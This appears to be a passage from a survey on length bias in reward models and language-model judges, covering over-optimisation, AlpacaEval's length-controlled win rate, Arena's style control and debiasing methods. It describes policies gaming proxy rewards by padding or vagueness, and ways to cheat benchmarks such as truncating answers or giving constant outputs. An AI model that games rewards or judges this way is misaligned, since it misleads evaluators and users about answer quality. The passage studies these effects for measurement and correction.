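The gold reward rose at first and then fell, though the score being optimised went on rising. For best-of-n, the gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty). The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

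Their analysis of noise helps to explain what role length could play. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the two have equal variance. Optimisation then keeps raising the gold reward, but only half as fast as the score, because the other half of any gain is noise. For the gold reward to fall, the reward model must give higher scores to some feature that does damage in large amounts. Length is a natural candidate, because a second paragraph may help the reader or make no difference, but a tenth is likely to make the answer hard to find.

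A bigger reward model or more labels delayed the fall in gold reward. In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. It is consistent with the WebGPT results, where tripling the penalty led to shorter answers and a smaller gain in reward, but length still accounted for most of the gain.

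*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) updates these experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It finds that performance grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the divergence exceeds that logarithm, further optimisation does not improve performance. Adding comparisons raises attainable performance very slowly. An increase from 10,000 to 100 million doubles the logarithm and improves performance by about 41%.

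A gold reward model is a convenient substitute for human judges, but a risky one where length is concerned. If it also favours long answers, it counts padding as an improvement, and its score starts to fall only after actual quality has. Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train directly on preference pairs.

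### Why averaging several reward models doesn't remove it

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging several of them should cancel out many of the mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out preference data, but they disagreed about the output of a policy trained against one of them, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

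Ensembles of five reward models did improve the choice of summary. When the largest of these reward models picked the best of several Reddit summaries, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five separate pretraining runs. A bigger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of their errors.

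Length was one of those errors. Reinforcement learning against the ensemble of separately pretrained models doubled the length of the summaries. In the preference data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, and both were much shorter than the trained policy's summaries.

Averaging fails because it can't remove a bias that the reward models share. Each model's score can be written as quality, plus b times the length, plus its own error. Averaging five such scores makes the error term much smaller but leaves the b × length term unchanged. If anything, length stands out more clearly against the noise. More cautious rules, such as subtracting the spread of the five scores from their average, can't help either when all five agree. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are useful near its training data but tend to be overconfident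 far from it, where reinforcement learning takes the policy.

Training also made lists more common. In a set of chatbot preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in list form, but after training the share rose to roughly half. A third reward, trained to check whether a summary is faithful to its source, instead made summaries shorter and reduced how many numbers they contained, presumably because a vague summary has fewer details that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble had learned this shortcut too.

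### The same pattern in other reward models

The WebGPT, Stack and RLCD models all came from one research group, but other groups found the pattern independently. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on a widely used set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The model's scores for 4,000 answers rose strongly with answer length.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested ten commonly used reward models. They asked GPT-4 to answer a set of instructions in three ways: concisely, with no special request, and in detail. All ten models scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. The average scores, from detailed to concise, were 4.09, 3.23 and 1.16, but the models use different scales, so the shared ranking is more informative than the averages. In 14 popular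 preference datasets, the preferred answers were also generally longer than the rejected ones.

This is good evidence that reward models of that period favoured fuller answers, but weaker evidence of length bias, since a detailed answer also contains more information. Human raters ranked the three versions in the same order, so on this test the reward models were reproducing a human preference, whatever its cause. When Hu and colleagues had 25 people who worked with language models compare the versions with GPT-4's standard answers, the detailed version won 62% of the time and the concise one 11%.

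### Current reward models

Among answers to the same prompt, the preference for length is now much weaker than in 2023, and it has reversed on one controlled test. Fein and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements, covering five reward models. One is based on DeBERTa and dates from 2023. The other four are more recent, with one from the Allen Institute for AI and three from Skywork, a family of open models that included the leader of a standard reward model benchmark at the time.

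The table starts with their test on school mathematics, giving the share of problems on which each model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one. The incorrect solutions were about as long as the concise correct ones. The last two columns give the correlation between reward and length, first among 64 answers to the same prompt and then across a whole benchmark of different prompts.

| Reward model | Concise solution | Verbose solution | Correlation within prompts | Correlation across prompts |
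|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.17 | +0.61 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.06 | +0.37 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +0.07 | +0.30 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +0.09 | +0.47 |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they had similar lengths. Its 83.7% comes from choosing the longer text, which was correct in that comparison. The recent models could distinguish them, but their accuracy fell by 7 to 25 points when the correct solution was wordy. The Allen Institute's model fell the most, to only slightly better than chance. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to overcorrection in the data curation mentioned earlier.

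The same Allen Institute model would look strongly biased towards length if you saw only the last column. Correlations across prompts mix any effect of length with differences between prompts. A request for an essay gets longer answers than a request for a date, and if essays also tend to get higher scores, reward and length will correlate even if length makes no difference within either group. Training and best-of-n sampling compare answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the relevant one. For one set of answers, the average size of the correlation across the five models was 0.32 with all prompts pooled and 0.10 within prompts.

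The 2023 correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 were also calculated within prompts, so the comparable range has fallen to between −0.06 and +0.17. By the earlier formula, a correlation of 0.13 makes the best of eight answers about 9 tokens longer, compared with 51 at 0.72. Better reward models can't explain all of this decline, because DeBERTa, which clearly favors long solutions, also had a correlation of only 0.17 on these prompts. The answers came from a model with only 1 billion parameters, and differences in their quality may have masked the effect of length. The contrast is clearer on mathematics problems, where the correlation was 0.30 for DeBERTa and between −0.02 and +0.03 for the four recent models.

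Other recent measurements suggest that a mild preference for longer answers remains. *PIKA* (2025), a project that builds training data with the help of a reward model, checked five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The reward model chose the longest candidate 30.8% of the time, against 20% by chance, and its chosen answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The correlation between length and reward was 0.31, but it pools all prompts and so probably overstates the effect. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, reports that a Skywork model penalised length and that ArmoRM, another open model, was neutral. The test used only three pairs of answers, so this is weak evidence.

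None of these measurements tracks a policy through training, and a reward model that looks neutral on a fixed set of answers may not stay neutral on the answers a policy learns to write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can establish that correcting a reward model for a bias such as length will work in training. The same corrected reward model can improve one starting policy and harm another. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces a harder test, drawn from human votes on chatbot answers, that uses cases in which the voters' choice conflicts with a preference for longer or more heavily formatted text.

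## AlpacaEval: a language model as judge, and length-controlled win rates

A language model judge needs only a prompt describing the task, whereas a reward model must first be trained on thousands of preference pairs. AlpacaEval, a cheap public benchmark released in 2023, uses such a judge. Its 805 instructions come from five older test sets and range from drafting emails to writing code.

For each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, the system under test writes one answer and a fixed baseline model writes another. In the version that most researchers use, GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, is both the baseline and the judge. The judge reads the two answers in random order and gives the probability that it prefers the tested system's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

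AlpacaEval's designers wanted a quick check on a chatbot they were developing. Dubois and colleagues explain that the designers randomised the order of the answers to cancel any preference for the first or the second, but didn't correct for length because human raters in their data had shown a similar preference for longer answers. This became a problem when AlpacaEval turned into a public leaderboard, because developers could now exploit the judge's preference for length much further than human raters would probably have let them.

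### Early evidence of bias in judges

To test how easily length could change the win rate, Dubois and colleagues added one line to GPT-4 Turbo's prompt. When they asked the model to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, the win rate was 64.3%.

A similar pattern appeared when Wang and colleagues (2023) compared 13-billion-parameter models with an older OpenAI model. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) reports that the win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a model's answers. Better models may also write fuller answers, so this correlation can't show why the judge preferred certain models.

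A test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer answer because the extra text adds no information. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list items, and inserted the rephrased items before the originals, so every point appeared twice. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

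GPT-4 could spot crude repetition, but it could still be swayed by less obvious padding, such as Chiang and Lee's needless calculations. People had related weaknesses. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

### Desirability and information mass

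Hu and colleagues argue that length is only a proxy for what a judge responds to. They assume that the quality of an answer is proportional to the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. *Desirability* is the probability that the judge would accept the answer regardless of its length, and it depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and tone. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by its conditional entropy given the instruction, roughly how much varied content it contains.

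To test the role of desirability, they had GPT-4 write answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail, while keeping the information mass close to that of its ordinary answers. All of these had win rates well below 50%. Repeating an ordinary answer three times also pushed the win rate below 50%, despite the added length. Asking GPT-4 for relevant or logical answers raised the win rate. To test information mass, they used the same three kinds of answer as in their tests of reward models, and the judge also ranked the detailed ones first and the concise ones last.

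The pasted answers are good evidence that this judge didn't simply reward length. The formula is harder to defend, because it adds a probability to an entropy and the two have no common scale. Entropy also doesn't distinguish facts the reader needs from facts the reader doesn't, so a judge that always prefers more information will still reward an answer that says too much.

Hu and colleagues also used their account to raise win rates on purpose. They prompted the models to give detailed, relevant and logical answers covering every side of the topic. Without further training, GPT-4's win rate rose from 50% to 70.2%, Llama 3 70B's from 34.3% to 56.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 15.5% to 29.9%.

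Their remedy, AdapAlpaca, compares answers in the same length range. GPT-4 writes five baseline answers to every instruction, one with up to 200 words, one with 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. If a system's answer has 250 words, AdapAlpaca compares it with the baseline answer from the 200-to-400 range. Sun and colleagues similarly compared a summary's ROUGE score with that of random sentences of the same length.

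Hu and colleagues used these baselines to measure how much of the benefit of training on preference pairs came from longer answers. In the 70-billion-parameter version of TÜLU 2, a family of open chatbots, this training lengthened the average answer from 184 words to 267. It raised the win rate by 8.3 points against the usual baseline and by 7.0 points against baselines of matched length. The smaller versions also gained less at matched length, but most of the gain remained in all three versions.

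Matching answers by length also has weaknesses. A range of 0 to 200 words can pair a 30-word answer with a 190-word one. And if a question needs only two sentences, a 900-word baseline answer is bound to contain padding, so a system that writes a similarly long answer isn't penalized for its length.

### How a length-controlled win rate works

Dubois and colleagues kept the existing answers and corrected the win rate afterwards. Their aim was to estimate what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices, similar to the one Stiennon and colleagues had fitted to human ratings of summaries. The probability that the judge prefers the answer of model m to that of baseline b on instruction x is

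logistic( θ_m − θ_b + φ_m,b × tanh( (len(z_m) − len(z_b)) / std(len(z_m) − len(z_b)) ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), and z_m and z_b are the two answers. The formula adds up three terms:

- θ_m − θ_b is the model term, the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
- The length term starts from the difference in length, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across the instructions. The tanh function squashes the result to between −1 and 1, and φ sets how strongly it affects the judge's choice.
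- (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x is the instruction term. γ_x reflects how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and the ψ values set how much that difficulty changes the tested model's chances. The baseline might be especially good at coding, for example.

Because of the squashing, each further increase in length adds less to the length term. If φ is 0.79, an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a length term of 0.79 × 0.76, or 0.60. At two standard deviations the term is 0.76, and it can't rise above 0.79.

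To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability of a win for each instruction, and average the results. Suppose that for one instruction the model term is 0.2, the length term is 0.6 and the instruction term is zero. The raw probability is logistic(0.8), or 0.69. Without the length term, it is logistic(0.2), or 0.55. If a second instruction has an instruction term of −0.5, its length-controlled probability is logistic(−0.3), or 0.43, and the average for the two is 49%.

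This construction keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate. Swapping the model and the baseline reverses the sign of every term, so if a model scores 55% against the baseline, the baseline scores 45% against the model. A model compared with itself scores 50%. Dividing the win rate by length would lose both properties.

The researchers first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard, then hold those values fixed and fit the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change any existing score. Separate fitting also gives each model its own φ, estimated only from that model's 805 comparisons.

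### What the correction changed

Dubois and colleagues tested the corrected score on six models, using the same three prompts as before.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
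| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The correction worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. The difference between their scores with the concise and detailed prompts fell from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo, and from 11 to less than 1 for Mixtral. The correction was less effective for the other models. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points from the detailed prompt, down from 15, and GPT-3.5 gained 6.2, up from 5.4. Dubois and colleagues report that a normalised measure of the spread fell from 25% to 10%. Part of that fall must come from the higher scores of models that write briefly, since the same number of points is a smaller share of a higher score. Some of the remaining movement may be justified,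 because a model told to be concise can leave out something useful.

With length control, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places on the leaderboard as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. The largest falls were among open models that had gone through RLHF. One of them, a version of Mistral that used a reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, fell eight places, from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues note that this fits the suspicion that developers of open models had been exploiting AlpacaEval's length bias.

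They also compared the ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation was 0.94 with the raw win rate and 0.98 with the length-controlled one. The improvement is suggestive, but chance could explain it (p = 0.07). Correlations this high are also easier to reach when the models range from very weak to very strong, as the systems did in the early tests of BLEU. In tests on another set of models for Auto-Arena, a project in which chatbots debate each other, the correlation with Chatbot Arena was 90.3% for the length-controlled win rate and 90.1% for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

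Removing the effect of length brought the judge's results closer to those of human voters, even though voters also like long answers. The judge's preference for long answers may have been stronger than the voters'. Or some developers may have tuned their models to this judge, in which case length would have raised their AlpacaEval scores more than their standing with voters.

### Useful content can disappear with the length term

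In causal inference terms, Dubois and colleagues treat length as a *mediator*, a step on the path from the model to the judge's choice. A model can win because its answers are better at any length or because they are longer, and the correction is meant to keep only the first advantage. But like the regression of Stiennon and colleagues, it also removes any gain from useful content that makes an answer longer.

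Hu and colleagues collected human votes that help show how much this matters. The votes covered the concise answers, the detailed answers, and answers that GPT-4 wrote with the prompt for raising win rates. People and the judge compared all three kinds with the usual baseline and with baselines of matched length. The table gives the win rates.

| GPT-4's answers | People, usual baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
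|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Win-rate prompt | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The length-controlled win rate estimates a choice between answers of equal length, so the human votes at matched length are a better standard for it than the votes in the first column, where people chose between answers of different lengths. The win rate is about 6 points above the matched-length votes for the concise answers and 2 points below them for the detailed ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable, but their conclusion rests on the difference of 7 to 24 points between the win rate and the first-column votes.

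The last row is harder to justify, because the correction seems to have removed an improvement that people could see even when length gave no advantage. At matched length, people still preferred the answers written with the special prompt 59% of the time, but the length-controlled win rate for these answers is no higher than for GPT-4's ordinary answers. However, the matched baselines are different texts, and if writing to a word limit made them worse, the 59% is too high.

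The correction also depends on the assumption that answers should be compared at equal length, which Dubois and colleagues list among its limitations. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) objects that many requests don't have one right length. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for a few sentences on a phone or several pages in a report. The paper proposes stating a length limit in the instruction, and builds a version of AlpacaEval that does so. For each of 802 instructions, the shortest answer from three leading models sets the limit and serves as the baseline. An answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, the judge compares it with the baseline as usual.

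This is close to the DUC rule for summaries, except that DUC cut off the surplus words instead of failing the whole summary. The penalty changed the ranking a lot. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit on 49.3% of instructions and had a win rate of 29.2%. Llama 3 70B broke it on only 10.2% and came first among the models tested, with 38.5%. The score therefore reflects both the quality of the answers and the ability to keep to a word limit, and the judge may still favour an answer that uses all the space allowed.

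### What the regression assumes, and how to game it

The regression gives each model a single length coefficient for all 805 instructions. An extra hundred words therefore has the same effect on the log odds whether the question calls for a date or an essay, provided the baseline's answers to the two questions are equally long. If the judge rewards detail in essays but penalizes it in short factual answers, the correction will be too small for one kind of question and too large for the other.

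The positivity requirement matters here too. If a model's answers are always at least three standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the squashed difference stays between 0.995 and 1, and the regression can't distinguish the length term from the model term. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* raises this problem about one of its own results. Training had lengthened a model's answers by 1,883 characters on average, so its length-controlled win rate may have been inaccurate. One remedy the paper suggests is to prompt models for shorter or longer answers until the data cover the missing lengths.

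Dubois and colleagues found a way to exploit the correction. A cheater takes a set of answers and cuts nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The system then loses whenever its answer is short and wins whenever its answer is about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the system would win most comparisons at equal length.

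They tried this with GPT-4's answers. The truncated answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but the correction without any safeguard raised it to 25.9%. The published version therefore adds a small penalty on large values of φ, so that the fit attributes poor results to the model first and only what remains to length. This reduced their score to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw figure. The penalty could also make the correction too small for a model that is always wordy, because the fit will tend to attribute good results to the model if the data can't separate length from quality.

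Two simpler corrections had different weaknesses. One computes separate win rates for the instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, then averages the two. Truncation raised this score by 40.8 points because a few good answers could make up a whole group. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Truncation raised this score by only 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression, but the correction reduced the effect of the concise and detailed prompts less than the regression did, and its result isn't a true win rate.

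In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed that a judge can be exploited by means other than length: giving the same uninformative output to every instruction can get a high length-controlled win rate.

Honest developers also optimise for the score. Zhao, Winata and colleagues combined several methods of training on preference pairs and raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B from 22.9% to 51.7%. By this measure, a model with 8 billion parameters was better than GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline. The training may well have improved its answers, but a gain that large is a reason to ask what else the judge was rewarding. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that the preferences of language model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of good behaviour.

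### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Human voters also respond to presentation. *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, began to correct for this. The site already used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn votes into scores, with one coefficient for the strength of each model. LMSYS added four more coefficients, for differences in the number of tokens, headers, lists and pieces of bold text. These measure the average effect of style, so the model coefficients estimate strength with style held equal.

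Each style difference has the form

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

which LMSYS then rescales so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If these coefficients are per standard deviation, as the rescaling suggests, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of votes. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Most of the apparent appeal of lists therefore came from their tendency to appear in longer answers.

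The next table shows how the controls changed some models' ranks. Models whose scores are too close to separate share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

GPT-4o mini's high rank had puzzled many users, and controlling for style moved it below most of the leading models. Although length had the largest coefficient, controlling for formatting changed the ranks of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini more than controlling for length did. A coefficient measures a feature's effect on a typical vote, but a model's change in rank also depends on how unusual its style is.

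Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, Arena's has a single length coefficient for all models, which it estimates from all the votes. A developer who truncated one model's answers could hardly change that coefficient, so the attack on AlpacaEval should have little effect on Arena. The shared coefficient also helps with a model that is always wordy, because Arena can estimate the effect of length from votes on other models. But the regression assumes that voters respond to length in the same way whichever model wrote the answer, even though one model's extra words may be explanation and another's padding.

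LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational and can't rule out a common cause of length and quality. It gives the example of a reasoning question, where a model that works through the steps may be more likely to reach the right answer and will also write a longer reply. The regression then attributes some of the reasoning's effect to length. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials to settle such cases.

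### Leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

Correcting for length has since become normal on leaderboards that use human votes. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still uses style control, and LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page lists the style-controlled ranking as the text leaderboard's default view in October 2026.

Arena has also extended its style controls with sentiment control, which accounts for the number of emojis in an answer and its tone. Another language model classifies the tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, according to Arena. With these controls, Claude 3.7 rose in the ranking, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell.

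The Llama model had already caused a dispute. In April 2025 the site published more than 2,000 of its comparisons and said that Meta should have made clearer that the model was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site also added the public version as a separate entry and tightened its rules. Statistical controls can lower the score of a model tuned to please voters, but they only adjust for features that someone has measured.

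The right correction also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that style affected votes on answers that use web search differently from votes on ordinary chat, so Arena switched the search leaderboard's default to plain Bradley–Terry scores while it studied the difference. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new kind of comparison that interrupts a user's ordinary conversation with a chatbot. It found two more biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a coefficient for each, as it had done for length.

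Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, launched a rival leaderboard in 2025 that also asks users to compare two answers in the middle of a conversation. In the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67% (users could also declare a tie). These figures are not adjusted for model quality, so they may partly reflect better models writing longer answers.

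The report's regression controls for length, formatting and loading time. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, and Claude Opus 4.1 from second to joint first. Users seemed to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, though there may be another cause. Long answers tend to take longer to finish, which makes the effects of length and loading time harder to separate.

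Unlike Arena, Scale AI measures length by the difference in token count. The gap between answers of 100 and 600 tokens therefore counts the same as the gap between answers of 3,000 and 3,500, although a reader would notice the first much more. There is no standard form for the length term, and the choice can affect which models gain from the correction.

Researchers who train models still use AlpacaEval's correction. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a new method for training on preference pairs, reports both the raw and the length-controlled win rate. Reporting both is sensible because a large gap between them shows that a result depends on length. The correction is less necessary for judges such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which showed no clear preference for padding in Soumik's test. Each φ describes one judge's response to one model, so changing the judge requires fitting the regression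 again.

Arena now also uses an automatic judge, AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional score within hours. Arena's *Product Changelog* dates it to July 30, 2026. Arena trains a reward model on millions of its users' votes instead of prompting a general language model. According to Arena, this reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than leading language models used as judges. In Arena's test on models released after the training data ended, the reward model's ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes.

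AutoEval could still have a length bias despite that result. A reward model trained on votes can learn the voters' preference for long answers, as earlier reward models did, and comparing it with more votes from the same users can't reveal a bias it shares with them. AutoEval calculates its scores with Arena's usual ranking method, so style control can still remove some of the effect. But the correction would work as intended only if the reward model responds to length about as strongly as the voters do, because the regression combines the reward model's votes on the new model with human votes on the others.

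## Reward models trained to ignore length

A leaderboard can correct for length after the votes are in. That is too late for a policy in training, because every reward changes what the policy writes next, so developers have tried to remove length from the reward itself. The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount for every token or character:

corrected reward = reward − α × length

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested this penalty with α = 0.001 per character, a value from earlier work. At that rate, an answer 600 characters longer than its rival loses 0.6 points more.

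### One penalty for every prompt

Suppose a reward model scores a padded 60-token answer about the capital of Australia 0.8 points above a correct 10-token one. It also scores complete 400-token instructions for changing a tyre 1.0 point above a 250-token version that leaves out the last steps, which is the right ranking. If we subtract α = 0.01 points per token, the padded answer about Australia still wins by 0.3 points, but the complete tyre instructions now lose by 0.5. No single α ranks both pairs correctly, because the short answer about Australia wins only if α is above 0.016 and the complete tyre instructions win only if it is below about 0.0067.

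The right α also varies between reward models, because their scores have no common scale. When Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank the systems on AlpacaEval, the same penalty improved most of the rankings, made one model's worse and had no effect on another's. The right α depends on the dataset too. In RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the two responses differ in length by less than 600 characters in 60% of pairs, compared with under 40% in AlpacaEval, so the same α changes AlpacaEval's results more.

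Even for one reward model, the right value can change during training. To remove the linear correlation between reward and length, α has to equal

correlation × (standard deviation of reward) / (standard deviation of length)

If the correlation is 0.6 and the standard deviations are 1 for reward and 50 tokens for length, α is 0.012. If training then doubles the standard deviation of length and the other two values stay the same, α should fall to 0.006, so the old penalty is twice as large as it should be. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *ODIN* that the relation between reward and length can keep shifting like this. They tuned a constant α by trial and error. The resulting policies were better at a given length than those trained without a penalty, but worse than those trained with the reward model they designed to replace the penalty.

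### Giving length its own part of the model

A developer can avoid choosing a penalty by training one part of the reward model to capture length and then discarding that part. Shen and colleagues did this with a *product of experts*, in which two models learn from the same preference pairs, with their outputs multiplied during training. The main expert had 7 billion parameters. The bias-only expert, meant to capture length, had 560 million and a higher learning rate, since small models that learn fast tend to pick up simple patterns. The researchers also added random noise to its input, which blurs the meaning of the words but doesn't change their number. During reinforcement learning, they used only the main expert's score.

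The main expert learns less about length because training adjusts it most on the pairs that the two experts together get wrong. Multiplying the experts' outputs is the same as adding their scores on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the bias-only expert scores the longer answer 2 points higher and the main expert scores both answers equally. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the combined model gives the longer answer an 88% chance of being preferred. If the raters did prefer it, the training signal is proportional to 0.12, compared with 0.50 if the main expert were trained alone. If they preferred the shorter answer, which length can't explain, the signal is proportional to 0.88.

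Training with the main expert reduced the growth in length by more than half. On one set of dialogues, ordinary RLHF increased the average length of an answer from 513 to 689 (probably characters, since the limit was 512 tokens), while training with the main expert increased it to 586. Human raters preferred the new policy's answers to those of ordinary RLHF 57% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. But the main expert still had some length bias. The rank correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.26 to 0.24 in the version based on LLaMA, and from 0.39 to 0.24 in the version based on BLOOMZ, another open model.

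The method does not specifically train the bias-only expert to learn length, so the expert may also capture useful features that are easy to learn. The expert's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion. Always choosing the longer answer is right about 58% of the time on dialogues from the same collection, so the largest version must have learned something besides length.

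Chen and colleagues gave the reward model an explicit instruction about length. ODIN is a single model with two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. Its training loss has three parts:

- a ranking loss, which fits the sum of the two heads to the raters' choices;
- a length loss, |correlation of the quality head with length| − (correlation of the length head with length), which is lowest when the quality head has no correlation with length and the length head has a perfect one;
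- an orthogonality loss, which pushes the two heads to use different directions in the model's internal representation.

A quality head with all its weights at zero would also have no correlation with length, so the researchers fixed the size of the weights to rule this out. After training, they discarded the length head.

On a test set of human preferences, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between reward and length was 0.422 for an ordinary reward model and 0.008 for ODIN, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But ODIN's accuracy was 82.4% when raters had preferred the longer answer and 45.4%, worse than chance, when they had preferred the shorter one. The ordinary model's figures were 86.8% and 39.3%. A reward that ignored length should do about equally well on both kinds of pair. One likely reason for ODIN's gap is that the length loss calculates its correlation over a batch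 of answers to many different prompts, and that correlation can be zero even if the model still favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

### Correcting the scores after training

Both of these methods require training a new reward model. Huang and colleagues correct an existing one using only its scores. They assume each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias at a given length, they average the scores of answers with similar lengths, or fit a smooth curve, giving nearby lengths more weight. The corrected score gap between two answers is the original gap minus the difference between their estimated biases.

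Suppose a 1,200-character answer scores 2.0 and a 400-character answer scores 1.5. If answers of those lengths score 1.4 and 0.6 on average, the expected gap from length alone is 0.8. The actual gap is 0.5, so after correction the shorter answer scores 0.3 higher. The curve adjusts to each reward model's scale, and calculating it for 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

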